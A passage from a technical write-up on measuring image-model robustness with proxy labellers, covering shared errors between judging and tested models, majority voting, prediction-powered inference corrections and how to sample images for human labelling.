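Training data seems to affect which models share errors more than architecture does. In the comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, models with different architectures but the same training photographs shared more errors than models with different data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) compared models' internal representations of images and found that the models group by both architecture and type of training. Models trained without labels formed one group that included both convolutional networks and transformers. Similar representations make similar errors more likely, but don't prove that they occur.

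Two models can also share a component, as LLaVA and CLIP share an image encoder. If that encoder gives two different pictures almost the same embedding, the language model attached to it has little information to tell them apart. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) used such "CLIP-blind" pairs to find failures in vision-language models, and sorted the underlying visual patterns into nine types. *SafetyPairs* (2025) tested a version of LLaVA that flags unsafe images. The model made more errors on pairs of images with opposite correct answers when the two images' CLIP embeddings were more similar. LLaVA and CLIP are therefore not fully independent checks on each other.

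Two models that rely on the same shortcut, such as texture or background, can give the same wrong label, because a misleading clue usually points to a particular class. In the FMR test, a ResNet trained with DeepAugment misclassified a fish with skin like a chicken's. A proxy that also relied on texture might label the fish a chicken too, which would hide the tested model's mistake.

Web data also contains many of the corruptions that testers use. When Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images with text, for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions, they easily found photographs with similar noise, blur, weather and compression. They also measured how far each benchmark lies from LAION with a feature distance called FID. A network, in this case a CLIP encoder, turns every image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$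 of two collections:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C. By this measure, ImageNet-C is much closer to the data that web-trained models learned from. But the measure depends on CLIP's features, so it may understate differences those features don't capture. Undamaged ImageNet photographs would also lie some distance from LAION, so corruption accounts for only part of either figure.

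How often a web-trained proxy shares errors with the tested model depends on what the tested model was trained on. If the tested model learned only from clean ImageNet photographs, the proxy, whose training data includes blurred images, will recognise many blurred images that the tested model misclassifies, and the two will share few errors. If the tested model also learned from web data, both will classify blurred images well and may fail on the same unfamiliar distortions. A low rate of shared errors on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't show that the rate will be low on a new perturbation.

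### How much a vote helps

A vote like the one in the FMR proxy helps most when the judges err independently. If three judges each have an error rate of 10%, the majority is then wrong on only 2.8% of the images (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). The benefit shrinks when the judges tend to fail together. Suppose that all three give the same verdict on 39% of the images, with the usual 10% error rate, and err independently on the rest. The correlation between any two judges' errors is then 0.39, and the majority is wrong on 0.39 × 10% + 0.61 × 2.8% = 5.6% of the images. If two of the judges always err together, the majority is wrong on 10%, because those two always outvote the third.

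Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a correlation of 0.39 among nine language models from seven families. They judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and Kohli scored them against the majority of 100 human annotators. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth, given an average correlation $\bar\phi$ between their errors, is

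$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

The nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise this number above 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other sets of items, the best judge was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting judges by accuracy, or estimating each judge's error rate, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost through correlation.

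A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge in the group. If two of three judges are wrong on the same 20% of items and the third is wrong on only 5%, the majority is wrong on 20%. *Diversity Matters* (2026) warns that weaker vision-language models with common training data can outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 language models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

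The FMR vote has this weakness if CLIP and CoCa usually fail together. The third model, the adversarially trained ConvNeXt, should be the most independent of the three because it didn't learn from web data. But its ImageNet training probably also makes it the judge most likely to share the tested models' errors. A judge trained on neither ImageNet nor the web data used for the other two would avoid this conflict, if one were accurate enough.

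One of the models Zhang and colleagues tested was also a ConvNeXt, which allows a rough check of whether sharing a design with a judging model raises a tested model's score. Its FMR fell 2.7 points, from 58.11% with CLIP alone to 55.38% with the three-model vote. Other tested models fell by 2.5 to 3.4 points, so the similar design gave it no visible advantage. The tested ImageNet models were all trained on the same photographs, so this comparison can't show whether the shared training data helped them all.

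Better voting rules can recover some of the loss. Bugaud took a vote within each model family and then among the families, so that a large family couldn't dominate. This raised accuracy by 18 to 26 points on the questions where the ordinary majority vote had picked the wrong answer. There were few such questions, and even the best method, which learned from labelled examples how to choose among the answers, improved overall accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.5 points.

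Choosing models from different families may help less than choosing more accurate ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied 15 language models that judged whether statements were true. If two models accept false statements at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share that both accept is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

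Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading the models' internal activity, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from a different family can share just as many errors if it makes more errors overall.

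The same researchers tested a way to find some shared errors without human labels. They gave each model a statement and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both statements is wrong about one of them, and two models that do so share that error. For images, a tester could ask whether the picture shows a ladle and, separately, whether it shows something other than a ladle. The check misses consistent mistakes, so two models that answer no to the first question and yes to the second will pass even if the picture clearly shows a ladle.

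### When shared answers do little harm

People sometimes give the same wrong answers as models. On the deceptive CIFAR-10 images, most labellers chose the tested model's answer over the source label. If a proxy also chooses that answer, it matches human judgement, and the tested model's answer should count as correct. Using source labels to count shared errors would therefore understate how well the proxy matches human judgement on such images.

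*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that attacks which worked across many vision models also influenced people who saw the images only briefly. But in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), attacks designed for artificial networks had almost no effect on people or on monkey neurons, even when the changes were easy to see. On images designed to deceive primates, the models' answers correlated only weakly with those of people and monkeys. A tester therefore can't assume that people would make an error just because the judging model and the tested model both make it.

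A much stronger proxy is a better safeguard, because shared errors can't outnumber the proxy's own errors. If a proxy gives the human label on 98% of the images, a tested model with 70% accuracy must score between 68% and 72%. The scores of two tested models could be wrong in opposite directions, so a difference of less than 4 points between them might be false. The FMR proxy offers less protection, because its small CLIP model is probably less accurate on clean ImageNet photographs than the models it judges.

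The 98% must also be agreement with people, not with source labels. On LAION-C's luminance checkerboard, EVA-G scored 97.2%, GPT-4o 80.1% and the average person 53.1%. If GPT-4o's result on a sample holds for the full set, both models must have given the source label on at least 77% of the images. So on at least 24% of the images, both gave a label that the average person did not choose. If GPT-4o supplied the labels, EVA-G would be marked correct on all of these images.

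## Correcting model labels with a small human sample

Adding more images to a test doesn't remove shared errors, because the proxy makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new images. A tester can use a few hundred human labels to estimate how much those mistakes change the score, as long as the labelled images are a random sample. The tester can then adjust the whole test's score by that amount.

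### The estimator

Survey statisticians have long used this idea under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to many other statistics and to predictions from any machine-learning model. In a robustness test, each image gets two scores. The proxy-based score $\tilde s$ is 1 if the tested model's answer equals the proxy label and 0 otherwise. The human-based score $s$ is 1 if the answer equals the human label. The proxy scores all $N$ images, people label a random $n$ of them, and the estimated accuracy is

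$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde s_j)$$

The first term is the score according to the proxy, and the second corrects it by the average difference on the labelled images. The variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}{N}$$

Since $N$ is usually much larger than $n$, precision depends mainly on how often the two scores differ.

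Suppose that a tested model matches the proxy on 80% of 10,000 images, and that people label 500 of them with these results:

| | Matches the human label | Doesn't match the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the proxy label | 68% | 12% |
| Doesn't match the proxy label | 2% | 18% |

The human-based score is lower on 12% of the images, which are the shared errors, and higher on the 2% where the tested model is right and the proxy wrong. The correction is 2 − 12 = −10 points, so the estimated accuracy is 70%. The differences have a variance of 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13, which gives a standard error of

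$$\sqrt{\frac{0.13}{500} + \frac{0.16}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 points. The formula treats the 500 images as separate from the 10,000, but such a small overlap hardly matters. The 500 human labels alone would give a standard error of $\sqrt{0.21/500}$, or about 2.0 points, and it would take roughly 260 more of them to reach 1.7. The uncorrected 80% has a standard error of only 0.4 points, despite being 10 points too high.

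The proxy helps show whether the 500 images happen to be easy. If the tested model had matched the proxy on 82% of them, its accuracy estimated from the human labels alone would probably have been about 72%. The corrected estimate would still be 70%, because the proxy's results on all 10,000 images show that the sample was 2 points too easy.

A poor proxy can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the proxy-based scores by a weight $\lambda$, which the tester calculates from the data:

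$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\tilde s)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(\tilde s)}$$

A useless proxy gets a weight near 0, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the example, the weight is 0.71, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and the proxy helps as much as about 345 extra human labels would, instead of 260.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on five ResNets using ImageNet's clean test photographs. It treated a small random set of the original labels as the human labels and used each ResNet's confidence in its own answer as the predicted score, with no separate proxy. The resulting estimates were as precise as those from about 50% more labels without the method, and the weighted version also ranked the five networks much more accurately than the labels alone did. Confidence may predict accuracy less well on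 perturbed images, which would reduce the number of labels saved, but the correction would still remove the bias.

The tester has to choose the proxy before using the human labels to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives this as a condition for valid results. If the tester tries ten prompts and keeps the one that agrees best with the 500 labels, the proxy will look more accurate on those images than it is on the rest, and the correction will be too small. It is safer to choose the prompt using 100 labelled images and calculate the correction from the other 400.

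*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for choosing the number of labels in advance. In the example, reaching a standard error of 1 point would take about 1,550 human labels with the unweighted estimator, or 2,100 without the proxy.

### Which images people should label

When the proxy works as a filter, the tester has to draw the human sample before the proxy rejects anything. Suppose that every 100 images in a test divide as follows:

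| | Images | Tested model gives the source label |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy accepts, people recognise the object | 57 | 41 |
| Proxy accepts, people don't | 3 | 1 |
| Proxy rejects, people recognise the object | 23 | 5 |
| Proxy rejects, people don't | 17 | not relevant |

The score on the filtered test is 42 / 60 = 70%. If people check only the accepted images, they find the 3 invalid ones, and removing these raises the score to 41 / 57 = 72%. The accuracy on all the images that people recognise is 46 / 80 = 57.5%, but finding this requires checking rejected images too. CLIP rejected more than half of the primate images in the FMR experiment with large steps, so the rejected group can be large. With a sample from all 100 images, the tester can estimate the share that are valid and the share that are both valid and correctly classified, correct each estimate with the formula above, and divide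 the second by the first.

The usual FMR protocol, with small steps, needs a different sample because every photograph ends with an accepted image. The search follows the tested model's gradient, so a tester could generate all 50 versions of 500 random photographs without a proxy. People would then look for the last version they still recognise, starting in the middle and halving the range each time. This would take about six judgements per photograph, or 3,000 in total, compared with up to 2.5 million for checking every step of the whole test. Halving the range assumes that an object doesn't become recognisable again after it has disappeared. A different person should judge each version of a photograph, because someone who has seen a clear picture of a monkey will recognise it more easily in a damaged one. The correction would be the average difference between the tested model's results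 on the versions people chose and on those the proxy chose.

Labelling more images doesn't fix a biased sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) demonstrated this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, using conversations in which users had rated a language model's responses. They made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as others. The estimated satisfaction remained biased as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Prediction-powered inference doesn't help, because its correction comes from the same biased sample. The same would happen if people mostly labelled images that someone had reported as odd.

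The sample should also cover each corruption, severity and class, since a proxy may handle noise well and blur badly. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) points out that existing estimators have no general solution when the labelled and unlabelled data have different distributions. Evaluators therefore can't rely on labels from foggy images to correct the score on snowy ones.

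A simple random sample can cover the groups unevenly, so it is better to draw a set number of images from each. ImageNet-C has 75 combinations of corruption and severity, so if people label 500 images, each combination gets 6 or 7 labels. The 500 labels together are enough for an overall score, but 6 or 7 are far too few to score one combination, such as motion blur at the highest severity. ImageNet-C also has 1,000 classes, twice the number of labels, so the tester can at best spread the labels over broad groups such as animals, tools and vehicles. If a group gets more than its share of labels, its results need less weight in the overall average.

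Kawano and colleagues improve the scores for small groups by pulling each group's estimate towards the value that a model fitted to all the groups predicts. A group's own estimate gets the weight

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d_i}$$

where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the true group scores vary around the model's predictions and $d_i$ is the variance of the group's own estimate. With 13 labels and the same rate of disagreement as in the example, the standard error for a group is about 10 points. If true scores typically vary by 5 points, the weight is 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, so the result depends mostly on the other groups. This makes the scores more accurate on average, but it can hide the one corruption on which the proxy is unusually bad.

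A tester can also group images by how likely the tested model is to be right. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) tested a small CLIP model this way. They sorted each dataset's images into ten groups, using confidence scores from that model or a larger CLIP, and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. This cut the number of labels needed about tenfold on CIFAR-10 and fivefold on photographs of cars, but saved nothing on a set of images from a simulated environment. They warn that the savings may shrink on images unlike the training data, and most robustness tests use such images. Sampling in proportion to size is still a safe choice, since it is almost never less precise than simple random sampling.

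### The limit on saved labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how many human labels a judging model can save at best. They proved that the answer depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the human-based and judge-based scores. Even with unlimited images for the judge to score, $n$ human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels. In the example $\rho^2$ is 0.43, so 500 labels can never be worth more than 875, however many extra images the proxy scores.

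Their main result limits how much a judge can help when it is no better than the tested model. Let $b$ be the tested model's true accuracy and $AG$ the share of images on which the two scores agree. If $0.5 \le AG \le b$, then $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels. The proof assumes that each answer is simply right or wrong, that the human-labelled images are a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box.

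The limit arises because an accurate model makes few mistakes, and a judge of similar quality makes about as many. Suppose a tested model is right on 90% of images and the judge-based score is wrong on 10%, split equally between false failures and missed ones. Then only half of the failures in the judge-based score are real, and 500 human labels combined with the judge give at most the precision of about 620 human labels alone. High agreement doesn't guarantee even this gain. If the human-based and judge-based scores are each 1 on 90% of images but statistically independent, they agree on 82% of images, yet the judge doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

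The factor-of-two limit is less of a problem for many robustness tests, because perturbations lower the tested model's accuracy. In the worked example, the scores agree on 86% of images and the tested model is right on 70%, so the limit doesn't apply. With a better proxy, whose score is wrong on 1% of images in each direction, 500 labels would be worth about 3,700 in a test of 10,000 images. The limit becomes a problem again at very low accuracy, because rare successes have the same effect in the formula as rare failures. For a model that is right on 30% of images, the limit applies when the scores agree on 50% to 70% of them.

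In practice, the method often saved fewer human labels than the limit allows. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions for language models, the factor stayed below two except when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. Dorner and colleagues point out that judging can be much easier than the task being judged, which would save more labels. This may be true of a filter that only has to decide whether an image still shows a ladle, while the tested model chooses among 1,000 classes. A proxy that labels the images lacks this advantage because it does the same task as the tested model.

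### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some researchers want to know whether a model is good enough to use without a correction. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. It compares the model with each person in turn:

1. Set one person aside and treat the others as the reference.
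2. For each image, calculate the share of the others who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person set aside.
3. Count how often the model does at least as well as that person ($\rho^f$) and how often the person does at least as well as the model ($\rho^h$). Ties count for both.
4. Test whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost.

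The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people, after a statistical correction for running several tests. Calderon and colleagues use an allowance of 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.

Suppose that on 100 images the model is closer to the others 8 times, the person is closer 12 times, and they tie on the remaining 80. Then $\rho^f$ is 0.88 and $\rho^h$ is 0.92. With an allowance of 0.15 the model wins clearly (p ≈ 0.01), but with 0.1 it doesn't (p ≈ 0.09). The tester should therefore fix the allowance in advance.

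Two of the ten datasets in the paper are images. In one, six trained annotators rated features of skin lesions. Gemini 1.5 Pro won against all six of them and GPT-4o against none, although the two models' ratings correlated almost equally well with people's (0.73 and 0.67). The models did well on questions about colour but poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a border was irregular. In the other, which has descriptions of tangram figures, only one of four models passed. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the method to data in which different people label different items, as is usual with crowd workers. It finds that about 100 items are often enough, and that models pass in about half of the set-ups, depending mainly on the task.

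A robustness score still needs correcting after the proxy passes Calderon and colleagues' test, although they write that researchers can then confidently rely on its annotations. The test doesn't involve the model being evaluated, so a proxy can pass and still share many of that model's errors. The test is useful for choosing between proxies or rejecting a bad one, but a failure doesn't always mean the proxy is bad, since a model is less likely to pass when people disagree a lot among themselves.

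### What to ask people

Prediction-powered inference treats the human labels as correct, so any flaw in the human study carries over to the corrected score. For example, shorter viewing times make more images invalid, which changes the set of images on which the tested model must succeed. Shen and colleagues chose 200 milliseconds to make the comparison with networks fairer. That suits a study of human vision, but it makes more sense to give people several seconds or unlimited time when the aim is to find out whether a picture still shows a ladle, and to report the time limit.

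Most of the studies described so far gave people a fixed list of classes, which lets them guess. If people recognise 60% of the images and guess on the rest, they will be right on 62.5% with 16 options and on 80% with two. A list can also suggest an answer that people would not have thought of. Free naming avoids both problems, but someone then has to match the answers to the classes. ImageNet has more than one hundred dog breeds, which few people can name, so "dog" may be a person's best answer even for a clear photograph. A reasonable compromise is to let people name the object freely and score their answers by broad class, if the tested model's answers are scored in the same way.

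An "unrecognisable" option reduces guessing, but some people choose it as soon as they have any doubt, while others almost never do. If everyone gives a best guess and a confidence rating instead, the tester can set a confidence cut-off afterwards and check whether the result depends on that choice. Images without a human label shouldn't count for or against the tested model, but the tester should report how many there are.

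The number of people labelling each image matters most for borderline images. If an image has two plausible answers and each person independently picks the more common one 80% of the time, the majority of three people will pick it 90% of the time, and the majority of five 94%. With one person per image, much of the apparent disagreement between people and proxy would be noise in the human labels, and the correction would count that noise against the tested model. Starting with three people per image and adding more only when they disagree is efficient.

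Shen and colleagues used qualification tests and hidden checks to exclude people who misunderstood the task or clicked at random. At 4.5 seconds per answer, as in the LAION-C experiment, having five people label each of 500 images takes only a little over three hours of total viewing time. Recruiting and instructing the participants would probably take longer.

### Sending only uncertain images to people

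If people relabel only the images on which the proxy is least confident, any confident mistakes it makes stay uncorrected. In the worked example, the proxy and the tested model share 1,200 errors across the 10,000 images. Suppose that the 500 least certain images contain 200 of these errors, along with 100 of the 200 images on which only the tested model is right. After people relabel all 500, the score falls from 80% to 79%, although the true accuracy is 70%. A random sample of 500 images would have given an estimate near 70%.

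Leaving out the uncertain images has a similar problem. Dorner and colleagues note that this biases the score if the judge's uncertainty is related to the tested model's performance.

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, describe a valid way to concentrate on uncertain images. Each image $i$ has some probability $\pi_i$ of going to people. Uncertain images get a higher probability, but no image gets zero. The estimate is

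$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde s_i + (s_i - \tilde s_i)\,\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if people label the image and 0 if they don't. Dividing by $\pi_i$ gives more weight to images that had little chance of selection, so the estimate is right on average even if the proxy's confidence is misleading. If every image has the same probability, this is ordinary prediction-powered inference. In their experiments, the method saved up to more than 80% of the labels that a study without predictions would need. Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024), in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, saved over 25% in each of three text-labelling tasks.

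Confident errors no longer bias this estimate, but they can make it very imprecise. Suppose the proxy is confident on 8,000 images and uncertain on 2,000, and the human-based and proxy-based scores differ on 1,400 of the 10,000. The table shows the standard error with about 500 human labels, calculated from Zrnic and Candès's variance formula.

| How the tester divides the labels | 200 of the 1,400 differences are on confident images | 1,000 are on confident images |
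|---|---|---|
| At random (about 400 confident, 100 uncertain) | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| Mostly uncertain (100 confident, 400 uncertain) | 1.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Evenly (250 confident, 250 uncertain) | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |

When most differences are on confident images, focusing human labelling on the uncertain ones is worse than ignoring the proxy, which would give 2.0 points. Each confident image that people label represents 80 images, so one shared error among these labelled images lowers the estimate by 0.8 points.

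Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found this problem in real survey data, where sampling by a poorly trained model's uncertainty did worse than random sampling. They mix the two kinds of sampling and estimate the best mixture from earlier labels or from a first batch. If those estimates are accurate, the result is at least as precise as with either kind alone. When the estimates may be wrong, they move the mixture closer to random sampling.

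For perturbed images, it is better to start by sampling at random within each corruption and severity, because the models tested on such images often stayed confident when they were wrong. The tester can use human labels for a few hundred of these samples to estimate how often the proxy's confident answers are wrong, then decide whether to send more of the uncertain images to people.
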